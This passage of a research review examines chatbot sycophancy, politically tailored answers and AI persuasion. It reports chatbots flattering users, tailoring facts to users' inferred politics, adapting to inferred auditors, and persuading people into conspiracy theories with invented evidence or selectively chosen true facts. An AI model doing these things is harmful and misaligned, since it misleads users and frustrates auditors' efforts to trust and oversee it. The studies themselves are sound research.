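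But it is unclear which chatbot caused the difference. In the live chat, the reported figures imply that people rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7 after the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. If they would have answered 4.2 without talking to either chatbot, the agreeable one inflated their rating by about a point. If they would have answered 5.2, the agreeable chatbot had no effect and the critical one made them reconsider.

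Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval, so a neutral chatbot would have been hard to build. A group that didn't talk to any chatbot would have avoided that problem.

The researchers tuned the agreeable chatbot in the live chat to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Across 11 such systems, the AI took the user's side in 51% of the forum disputes in which readers had blamed the user. Someone who takes a quarrel to a typical chatbot may therefore end up less willing to apologize than if they had taken it to a blunt friend, though not necessarily less willing than if they had kept it to themselves.

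### An ordinary chatbot compared with no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann included the comparison missing from the study of quarrels. Each of their 1,500 participants did ten of the thirty tasks, and in most tasks their pay depended on their choices. In one, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters double whatever she sends, but there is a 10% chance it will be lost. Other tasks include estimating a tax bill, choosing how much to invest in shares and deciding how many dull counting jobs to do for pay.

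After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending a lot or a little. In about a third of cases, they then chose without talking to an AI. In another third, they first talked for a few minutes with a standard chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. In the remaining third, they talked with an extra-agreeable version instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning and their reasons. Half of the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2. By default, the participant's opening message included their leaning, so the chatbot could agree with it from its first reply.

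| | No chat | Standard chatbot | Extra-agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the average choices of people leaning in opposite directions | 1.03 SD | 0.81 SD | 1.00 SD |
| Change in the gap compared with no chat | – | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD (could be chance) |

With the standard chatbot, each side moved about 0.11 SD towards the other, closing roughly a fifth of the gap. Making the chatbot extra agreeable largely removed this moderating effect but did not push the sides further apart than they would have been with no chat.

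Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. About 82% wrongly predicted that it would push the two sides apart. Only six predicted that the chatbot would bring people together even though its sycophancy would work in the opposite direction.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the standard chatbot made participants' choices more moderate because it told them things they had not considered. A participant who leans towards taking on many counting jobs has probably thought about the money but may have overlooked how tiring the work is. In one conversation, the chatbot supported a participant's plan to do more jobs but added that repetitive work often feels longer than people expect. Even if most of the chatbot's arguments favour the user's side, the few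 against it may be the ones she had not considered.

Several results support this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the standard chatbot made errors 0.12 SD smaller. The balance of arguments also predicted the effect on choices better than flattery did. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts mattered more than validation. Extra thinking time is a weaker explanation, because the extra-agreeable chatbot also gave people time to think but barely narrowed the gap.

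The size of the narrowing is uncertain because it depends partly on the measure used for three of the thirty tasks. These tasks offered only two options, so a person who had already settled on one could only move towards the other, and any random wavering would look like moderation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with people's stated confidence in each option, the narrowing across all thirty tasks fell by more than a third, from 0.21 to 0.13 SD.

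A smaller gap between the two sides is not always an improvement. On questions with a correct answer, people became more accurate, which shows that they learned something. But the question of how much money to give a stranger has no correct answer, and the two sides may have moved closer on it simply because everyone was getting similar advice.

### Why the results differ

The experiments look less contradictory when similar comparisons are put side by side.

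| Comparison | Findings |
|---|---|
| Standard chatbot, compared with no chat or an irrelevant one | No significant change in extremity (Rathje and colleagues); gap between sides narrowed by 0.22 SD (Conlon and Schwardmann) |
| Chatbot instructed to agree, compared with no chat or an irrelevant one | Extremity up 2.68 points (Rathje and colleagues); no reliable change in the gap (Conlon and Schwardmann); no increase in confidence (*AI Weakens*) |
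| Chatbot instructed to disagree, compared with an irrelevant chat | Extremity down 2.28 points (Rathje and colleagues); confidence down (*AI Weakens*) |
| Agreeable chatbot, compared with a critical one | Feeling in the right up 1.03 points out of 7 in live chat (Cheng and colleagues) |

Neither experiment in the top row found that a standard chatbot pushed people further towards their own side. The harmful effects all come from comparisons in the lower rows, where researchers had instructed a chatbot to agree with the user or compared it with one that criticized the user.

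Using a critical chatbot as the comparison can make the effect of agreement look much larger. If Rathje and colleagues had left out the conversation about pets, they would have reported that people were about 5 points more extreme after the agreeable chatbot than after the disagreeable one. Only a little over half of that difference came from the agreeable chatbot making people more extreme. Cheng and colleagues' results can't be divided this way.

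Special instructions also matter more the further they push a chatbot from its usual behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the extra-agreeable chatbot, and about two-thirds were less one-sided than the standard one. The agreeable chatbot that Cheng and colleagues used in live chats endorsed users as often as ordinary commercial chatbots do, so its instructions are a less serious objection.

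The results in the middle rows still conflict, because an agreeable chatbot made people more extreme about politics but not about the economic tasks. One possible reason is that most of the economic tasks paid for good choices, whereas answering "strongly agree" to a question about gun control has no financial consequence. Another is that people were more familiar with the political topics. Someone who has followed the gun debate for years has probably heard the main arguments on both sides, so a few sentences from a chatbot may offer encouragement but no new information. A person who has just read the rules of an unfamiliar game has more to learn.

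No study has directly tested either explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann found no reliable difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, which suggests that their result extends beyond arithmetic. But they accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions tied to a person's identity, and estimating a stranger's tax bill is not such a question for most people.

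### Whether users want more agreement

If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, the average effect of a standard chatbot may not predict what happens when they can choose. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated affirming replies 9% to 15% better than critical ones and said they were about 13% more likely to return to the adviser. They often called the agreeable AI "objective" or "fair", and those who thought their adviser was more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. Cheng and colleagues fear that companies will make models more sycophantic by training them to satisfy users.

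Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated the extra-agreeable chatbot slightly less useful than the standard one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less enjoyable. Participants were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this difference could be due to chance. They showed a much clearer preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o.

These findings are compatible because the alternatives were different. Most people would rather hear agreement than criticism, but once a chatbot is already fairly supportive, more support may add little and start to annoy them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already be supplying about as much validation as users want. They found no significant trend towards more one-sided arguments among models released from 2024 onwards. They also found no sign that people sought the AI's help on the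 tasks where it was most polarizing for them. People mostly wanted help with complicated tasks and tasks with a correct answer. The chatbot also narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

The UK AI Security Institute also found that models became more sycophantic the more certain the user sounded. A message beginning "I am convinced" drew more agreement than one beginning "I believe", and a plain statement drew less than either. A person who leaves one conversation more certain of her view may therefore phrase her next question more firmly and receive more support. An experiment with a single conversation would miss this feedback loop, and even the experiment with a 21-day follow-up tested only one conversation.

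### Becoming surer while moving away from a first view

The standard chatbot made Conlon and Schwardmann's participants more certain of their choices, even though on average they had moved away from their first leaning. Suppose a participant leans towards sending the stranger most of her $3, talks to the chatbot and then decides to send $1.50. The experimenters ask how certain she is that the best amount for her is between $1.40 and $1.60. A confident answer means she is sure of the choice she has just made, not that she is more attached to her earlier leaning.

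The researchers also asked how certain people were that the best choice lay above a set threshold rather than below it. The standard chatbot did not make the two sides more confident in opposite directions. The gap between them narrowed by an estimated 0.05 SD, a small change that could be chance. If the study had asked only how sure people were of their final choice, its results could easily have looked like evidence of entrenchment.

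New information often changes people's minds and makes them more certain at the same time. Suppose a man estimates someone's tax bill at $9,000, give or take $1,000, and a chatbot then gives him an independent estimate of $8,000 that he considers equally reliable. He should lower his estimate to $8,500 and be more certain of it, with a margin of about $700 instead of $1,000.

But the extra-agreeable chatbot raised certainty more than the standard one did and improved accuracy less, so a rise in certainty alone doesn't show whether a conversation was helpful or flattering. The 4-point rise that Rathje and colleagues found after agreeable conversations is more worrying because people's attitudes also became more extreme, but it doesn't show how those people would treat a good argument from the other side.

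None of these experiments gave people new evidence from an outside source after the conversation and measured how far their views moved. Rathje and colleagues asked about gun control again after the chat, and Sevi and Mekik asked about confidence again after 10 to 21 days. If someone left the gun control chat 4 points more certain, her ratings don't show how much weight she would give a new study of gun laws.

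## Whether people are shown only what fits their question

A person may not revise a belief because they never see the evidence against it. Suppose Priya and Tom wonder whether coffee does most people more good than harm. Priya is 60% confident that it does, and Tom is 40% confident. Priya asks a chatbot whether coffee protects the liver and whether it lowers the risk of diabetes, and learns that it does both. Tom asks whether it disturbs sleep and whether it raises blood pressure, and learns that it does both. All four answers are true, and neither person knew the answers beforehand. Suppose also that the answers are independent evidence, with each of Priya's favouring coffee 3 to 1 and each of Tom's counting against it 3 to 1.

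Priya's odds rise from 1.5:1 to 13.5:1, or 93%, and Tom ends at 7%. The gap between them has grown from 20 points to 86, although both followed Bayes' rule and the chatbot was not sycophantic. It grew because they asked different questions, not because either became less responsive to evidence. If they then compare notes, Priya should fall back to 60% and Tom should rise to 40%.

Measured in log-odds, the change in a person's belief equals their responsiveness times the total strength of the evidence they saw. Priya and Tom both have a responsiveness of 1, but her evidence adds up to +2.2 and his to −2.2. Someone whose belief doesn't change may be ignoring the evidence, or may not have seen any that would change anyone's mind. Researchers can measure the evidence by saving people's questions and the answers they got, then asking raters who don't know those people's beliefs which way each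 answer leans. They have to show everyone the same evidence to measure responsiveness.

### Questions that lean towards an answer

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly about the evidence people are shown. They argue that people type queries that reflect what they already think, and that search engines and chatbots answer those queries narrowly, so people's beliefs change less than they would with broader results.

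People's search terms tend to lean toward what they already believe, but only weakly. Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and for a search term they would use to learn more. Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned one way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The correlation between people's beliefs and the lean of their terms ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. In another group of 713 people, who each picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of this group said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, so most of the leaning was probably unintentional.

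The second step has stronger support. In six experiments with 1,658 people, Leung and Urminsky assigned each person one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". People ran the search on Google and then rated their beliefs. The two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 SD on crime, 1.08 SD on caffeine and 1.39 SD on nuclear energy. To check that the wording of the query wasn't responsible, the researchers showed 251 other people identical results under different queries and found no difference in their beliefs.

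Chatbot answers had a similar effect. Another 774 people read a reply from ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to one of the opposite queries. Their beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about 0.5 SD depending on which reply they read, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. The gap was smaller than with Google on nuclear energy, larger on crime and about the same on petrol prices, so the chatbot wasn't consistently narrower. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and some later systems rewrite the question before they search. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing change "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it didn't do this reliably, and they still found the narrow search effect when people used Bing to ask about caffeine.

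One-sided search results can affect what people do. In a laboratory in the Netherlands, 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Among those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

The third step, that people's own wording keeps their beliefs in place, is the least secure. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people about caffeine before and after a search. Half used their own search term, and the other half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who differed by one point before the search differed afterwards by an average of 0.64 points if they used their own terms and 0.55 if they used the common one. So people moved closer together in both groups, but slightly less when they chose their own words. Leung and Urminsky report that this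 difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but they give its size as 0.14. The two slopes, 0.64 and 0.55, differ by only 0.09, which could be chance given their precision.

Even on the more favourable reading, the wording of people's searches explains little of why their beliefs persisted. The slant of their search terms accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, and most of the influence of their earlier beliefs remained when everyone ran the same search.

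### Reminders and broader answers

Asking people to correct for their own narrow searches helped only partly. In a study of 130 people, final beliefs correlated at least as strongly with original beliefs among those who searched twice (0.73) as among those who searched once (0.58). The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

In a larger study, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Some first considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite term. This cut the gap between the two groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. Leung and Urminsky stress that the gap didn't disappear, but roughly halving it with one question seems a respectable result, close to what Enke achieved with an on-screen reminder. However, people who remember that evidence is missing still don't know what that evidence is.

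Leung and Urminsky therefore changed the results instead. They built their own search engine and chatbot, let people write their own queries, and secretly gave some of them broader answers. They told the broader chatbot to cover pros and cons and several perspectives, and the narrow one to give the most relevant and accurate answer. Higher scores below mean a more favourable belief about caffeine, or about how thinking ability changes with age. The last column is calculated from the reported test statistics.

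| Topic and tool | People | Belief after narrower results | Belief after broader results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 0.3 SD |
| Age and thinking, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 | 0.4 SD |
| Age and thinking, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 | 0.4 SD |

People rated the broader answers just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones, which matters to any company considering them. But these experiments measured beliefs only after the search. They show that broader answers left people with different beliefs, and Leung and Urminsky infer that broader answers made people update more. Suppose the people in the chatbot study had started at an average of 4.0. Then those who got broad answers would have barely moved, while those who got narrow answers would have fallen by 0.6 points, so the narrow answers would have caused more updating. Measuring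 beliefs before the search as well would have shown which group updated more.

A more balanced answer is also not necessarily more accurate. Suppose nine studies count against a claim and one supports it, all independent and each favouring its conclusion 2 to 1. Someone who starts out 80% confident in the claim should drop to about 1.5% after reading all ten. If a chatbot presents one study from each side, the two cancel out and she stays at 80%. Dubey, a researcher on a news chatbot that presents multiple viewpoints, similarly told PsyPost that balance on issues like climate change is not a neutral act. A measure of what people are shown should compare it with the whole body of evidence, not with an even split.

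### Chatbots compared with internet search

People who don't ask a chatbot often use a search engine, which may answer just as narrowly. Luettgau and colleagues compared the two in a UK trial and found that both improved people's political knowledge by similar amounts. The question is practical because the same team's survey of 2,499 adults suggests that about 13% of eligible UK voters may have used chatbots for political information before the 2024 election.

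The trial also measured whether people agreed with statements of trust or distrust in institutions, experts, the media and technology. Researching a topic with a chatbot or with search had no clear effect on trust, and the estimated difference between the two was 0.03 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.14). People who researched a topic came to agree somewhat more with progressive political statements and less with conservative ones, by about the same amount with both tools.

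The difference on extremism was almost exactly zero, but that measure counted only people who crossed the centre of the scale, so it would have missed Priya and Tom. Luettgau and colleagues also set the centre at 3.5, but the middle answer on a seven-point scale is 3 if the scale starts at 0 and 4 if it starts at 1, so a neutral answer counted as taking a side.

Similar outcomes don't show how one-sided either source was, because the two groups would also have similar results if the chatbot and the search engine both gave people what their questions asked for. The comparison is also becoming outdated, because many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results and many chatbots search the web. The trial also tested people right after their research. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses the trial's result alongside other research suggesting that people may learn less deeply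 from AI summaries than from web searches.

### The same question from different people

What a user searches for affects the answer, but a chatbot can also respond to who seems to be asking. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one AI model talk to another. A DeepSeek model played users with five political outlooks, from far left to far right, in three tones. It argued about immigration, elections and vaccines with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, and with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The simulated users argued for their views but never stated their ideology. The researchers repeated each combination of outlook and tone 100 times.

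The researchers measured which news sources the chatbots recommended, how much they came to agree with the user, and how they answered the same factual questions at the end.

| | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| News sources | Fitted the user's politics; liberal and centrist outlets went to a wider range of users | Fitted the user's politics; conservative outlets, especially Fox News, went to a wider range of users |
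| Flat denial that many illegal immigrants voted in 2020 | About 60–70% for far-right users, over 85% for centrists and liberals | About 65% for far-right users, 75% for liberals |
| Denial that vaccines do more harm than good | Nearly always, for everyone | Usually over 90%, slightly less for some far-right users |
| Main cause of global warming | Human activity, for everyone | Human activity, with slightly more mention of natural causes to conservatives |

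The chatbots therefore tailored their factual answers mostly on elections, often by changing the emphasis. When a chatbot didn't give far-right users a flat "no", it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigations had found no evidence.

*AI Pandering* also reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This result is harder to interpret because the two sides argued for claims that don't always conflict. A chatbot can, without contradicting itself, agree with a liberal that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety and with a conservative that people have a right to question official medical claims. The DeepSeek model that tried to persuade the chatbot also judged when it had succeeded.

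Simulated users also express their politics more clearly than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues treat the estimates as an upper limit. They looked for the same pattern in 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with older ChatGPT models. They scored wording from −1 for liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". Each one-point difference in the user's wording was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's. This is some evidence that chatbots adapt to users outside the laboratory, although a chatbot can repeat a user's term without changing the facts it presents.

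*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested newer systems in 7,500 conversations and found that they differ greatly. Scripted users revealed a randomly chosen view before asking a question such as whether abortion should be legal. On a scale from 0 (never legal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. An audit that scored refusals as moderate answers would have missed much of this variation. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave firm answers regardless of who asked, which fits the small differences Bisbee and colleagues found on vaccines and climate.

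A user's politics can affect later answers even if the current question doesn't reveal them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers put political statements into ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions and then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers shifted with the stored politics, so neutral wording wouldn't have prevented the shift. Auditors may not avoid the problem by leaving out all information about the user, because *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models adapt to the kind of person they infer is testing them.

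### Moderate answers and moderate people

An analysis in the *Financial Times* seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (2026), Burn-Murdoch reported that chatbots nudge people away from the most extreme positions. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. Hardliners on both sides moved towards the middle, even when the chatbot knew their politics.

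This analysis also used simulated users. According to Hvylya, a news site that summarized the article, each chatbot discussed 61 topics from a large American election survey with these users, half of whom had a political persona based on real Americans' beliefs. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), says Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's final view as 80% of their first view plus 20% of the chatbot's answer.

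If so, the analysis assumed that users would move and measured only the direction. Suppose two users start at 0 and 10 on a ten-point scale. If a chatbot answers 5 to both, the formula puts them at 1 and 9. If it tailors its answers, giving 3 to the first user and 7 to the second, they end at 0.6 and 9.4, which still counts as moderation. The gap can grow only if the chatbot's answers are further apart than the users were. Real people might ignore the answer, or focus on the part they like.

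The analysis is still informative about what chatbots write, and it is compatible with the audits that found tailoring. GPT-5.5's answers on abortion differed by 3.6 points depending on the user, but both scores, 8.4 and 4.8, are less extreme than the views of someone who wants abortion always or never legal. Testing whether such answers moderate anyone's views requires experiments on people, such as Conlon and Schwardmann's, in which a standard chatbot brought the two sides closer.

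People can also choose which chatbot to ask. Burn-Murdoch accounted for this with polling data on which platforms each party's supporters prefer, but those preferences could become stronger. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People who sort themselves like this will get different answers to the same question even if neither bot adapts to its user.

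## Persuasive dialogues and whether their effects can be undone

If people keep false beliefs partly because they never see the evidence against them, a chatbot that supplies that evidence should change their minds. Psychologists have tested this on conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for resisting counterevidence. But changing someone's mind once doesn't show how easily it would change again, and few experiments have measured this.

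### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model. With some participants, the model argued against the theory and responded to the evidence they had given. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

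In the first experiment, with 774 people, the arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about a fifth in both. The researchers questioned the first group again after ten days and after two months, and detected no rebound. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief, the difference would have been 12.7 points.

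A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true. A few participants had named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and their belief in them did not detectably fall. This result is encouraging, but these participants made up only 1.2% of cases, too few for a precise estimate.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then looked for the cause by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. In an experiment with 1,290 people, belief fell by 10.9 points after the usual conversation but by only 3.8 when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Shorter replies made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate or warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

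A second experiment used the newer GPT-5.2 and tested whether people needed a conversation at all:

| What people received | People | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about their theory | 336 | 14.6 points |
| One message about their theory | 364 | 11.8 points |
| Conversation about something else | 203 | 1.4 points |

After adjustment for people's starting beliefs, the single message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation. The margin of error runs from 58% to 101%, so the conversation's back-and-forth may have added a lot or nothing.

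Before the conversation, participants also said whether they had heard many arguments against their theory and discussed it with people who disagreed. There was no sign that those who had were harder to persuade, though they should have been if a belief hardens each time it survives a challenge. Agreement among friends and family made no detectable difference either, but that result is less reassuring. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the unrelated chat, compared with about 13 points overall.

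People who said that the counterarguments they had heard before were weak were one group that did change their beliefs less. Someone who had heard only bad arguments should, if anything, respond more to good ones. The smaller change therefore looks more like the result of a habit of judging opposing arguments harshly, though some of these people may have held theories that are harder to refute. The researchers ran many such comparisons after seeing the data, so a difference like this could easily turn up by chance.

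The size of the drop in belief did not depend detectably on how strongly people had believed the theory. But a drop of 13 points from 65% cuts the odds by a factor of 1.7, and the same drop from 95% cuts them by a factor of 4.2. The firmest believers therefore moved most in log-odds, as far as answers near the end of the scale can be trusted. Even so, they and everyone else may have moved too little. A person who was 95% sure that NASA faked the Moon landings and gave full weight to the evidence that it didn't would end up far below 82%.

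### Talking people into them, and back out

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people can revise what an AI has led them to believe. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning one they rated between 25 and 75 on the same scale. The AI then argued either against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

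Afterwards, everyone in the bunking groups read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen some. They then talked with a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the first AI's hidden instructions, and which rebutted its false claims one by one. Finally, they rated the theory a third time. These are the average changes in belief, in points, in the first two experiments:

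| | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,092 | 814 |
| After debunking | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| After bunking | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Change from the correction that followed bunking | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Final belief after bunking and correction, compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

The AI was about as good at making people believe a theory as at making them doubt it, and the correction more than reversed the increase in belief. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. The participant gave up the belief within minutes despite having been almost certain of it, whereas many of the studies of agreeable chatbots treat a rise in certainty as a warning sign.

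Students in the firefighter experiments kept part of their belief after learning that the cases were invented, whereas these participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. A likely reason is that the firefighter experimenters only withdrew evidence, while the second AI also gave people reasons to disbelieve the theory and other explanations for what they had seen, for example that the trails behind aircraft are ordinary condensation.

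The correction therefore did two things at once, so it is hard to say whether it completely removed the false claims' influence. In the first experiment, people started at about 55. Bunking raised them to about 69, and the correction lowered them to 49. Debunking alone left people at about 43. If the correction had removed the effect of bunking and then worked as well as an ordinary debunking conversation, it would also have left people at about 43. They ended about 6 points higher, and in the second experiment the gap was nearly 10 points.

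The correction may have made a weaker case against the theory because it was meant to rebut particular claims. Or the false claims may have continued to have some influence after they were corrected, as they did in the studies of continued influence. A group that read the same rebuttals without first hearing the false claims would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the experiments didn't include one.

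Bunking at least showed no sign of making people resist correction. The correction changed their beliefs more than debunking changed the beliefs of people who had heard nothing in the theory's favour. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory after the first conversation. Writing out an explanation had made the firefighter students hold their beliefs more firmly, but the correction still reversed the effect of bunking in this experiment. People in its debunking groups also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed low, so the reversal was probably not just a drift back to people's original answers.

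Correcting false beliefs would ordinarily be harder, however. This correction came immediately after the false claims, before people had time to repeat them to friends or forget where they had heard them. It came from an AI with access to exactly what each person had been told, which a doctor or a newspaper would not have. And people had just confirmed that they had probably been deceived, which is close to being told that the earlier evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. This also gave them a strong hint about the answer the researchers expected.

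It is unclear how much of the reversal came from that disclosure and how much from the rebuttals. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are less persuaded when they know a chatbot intends to persuade them. However, the similar warning in *Just the Facts* made no detectable difference. The source of a correction may matter too, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

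Participants were also unsure of the theory to begin with, and they had believed it for only minutes when the second AI dislodged the belief. None of them had friendships or years of reading built around it. They gave their last rating immediately after the correction, so we don't know whether the false claims regained any influence later.

### True statements in a misleading case

In the third experiment, with 818 people, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but bunking now raised it by only 4.6.

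This happened partly because the AI often failed to follow its instructions. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, it did not argue for the theory, and in many of these it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. But when the AI did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as when the same model was free to lie. These comparisons are between separately recruited groups, so they are less secure than the comparison of bunking with debunking within each experiment.

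A model can evidently make a good case for a false theory by choosing which true things to mention, as the bot with true headlines did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. Such a case is hard to correct because it contains few or no false claims to rebut. Someone correcting it would have to notice what the AI left out and then supply it.

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four models that were among the most advanced at the time and were all allowed to invent evidence. Bunking raised belief by 23 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 with Grok 4 and 16 with Gemini 3 Pro. Belief fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2 because that model argued against the theory in most conversations and refused outright in others. Participants did little to protect themselves from falsehoods. In the first two experiments, they rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's.

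Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, and people who often used AI moved less. The second finding is relevant to whether AI use makes people harder to persuade, but can't settle it. Frequent users may have learned to be wary of AI claims, or they may have differed from other people before they ever used a chatbot. Their resistance to AI may also not extend to other sources of persuasion.

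### How long political persuasion lasts

Political persuasion experiments are much larger, but most measure only whether an effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation changed people's views more than a 200-word message by the same model did, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Models were most persuasive when instructed to pack the conversation with information. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

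Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that campaigned for a candidate. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a conversation raised support for the candidate by 2 or 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising does on average. The conversations moved opponents more than existing supporters, which fits the finding in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect may differ when people don't know.

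The longest follow-up is by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the AI was more persuasive than every group. Five to ten months later, they again questioned 2,782 of the people who had heard the arguments. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. Most of the AI's effect had also disappeared, but some remained.

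Chatbots can also pull people towards the middle. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans discuss support for Ukraine with GPT-4o. One version argued for keeping support at its current level, the middle answer on a seven-point scale. It reduced polarization, which Walter defines as the distance between people's answers and the middle, by about 20 percentage points compared with a second version. But the second version was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their view, so part of the gap could come from validation pushing people away from the middle.

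A month later, Walter asked the same people about Ukraine again in a survey disguised as someone else's unrelated study. The reduction was still statistically significant among the 70% who took part, and the disguise makes it unlikely that they were answering to please the researcher.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration, found no significant difference between the chatbot, paid human persuaders and a plain list of the same arguments. People moved about 10 percentage points closer to the middle with all three. But Walter compared people only with their own earlier answers and had excluded everyone who started at the middle. Random changes in people's answers would therefore tend to look like moderation, as they did in the two-option tasks in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

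| Study | Topic | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | Conspiracy theories | 16.8 points | No detectable decline after two months |
| Walter | Support for Ukraine | About 20 percentage points | Still significant after one month |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | British political issues | About 10 points (GPT-4o) | 36–42% left after one month |
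| Lin and colleagues | Election candidates | 2–3 points | About a third left after one month |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after five to ten months |

Nobody has shown why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better than most of the political effects. One possibility is that politics is hard to avoid. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to support higher immigration will probably hear the opposing arguments within days, while someone who has given up a conspiracy theory about the Moon landings may not hear about them again for months.

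### What a lasting effect can mean

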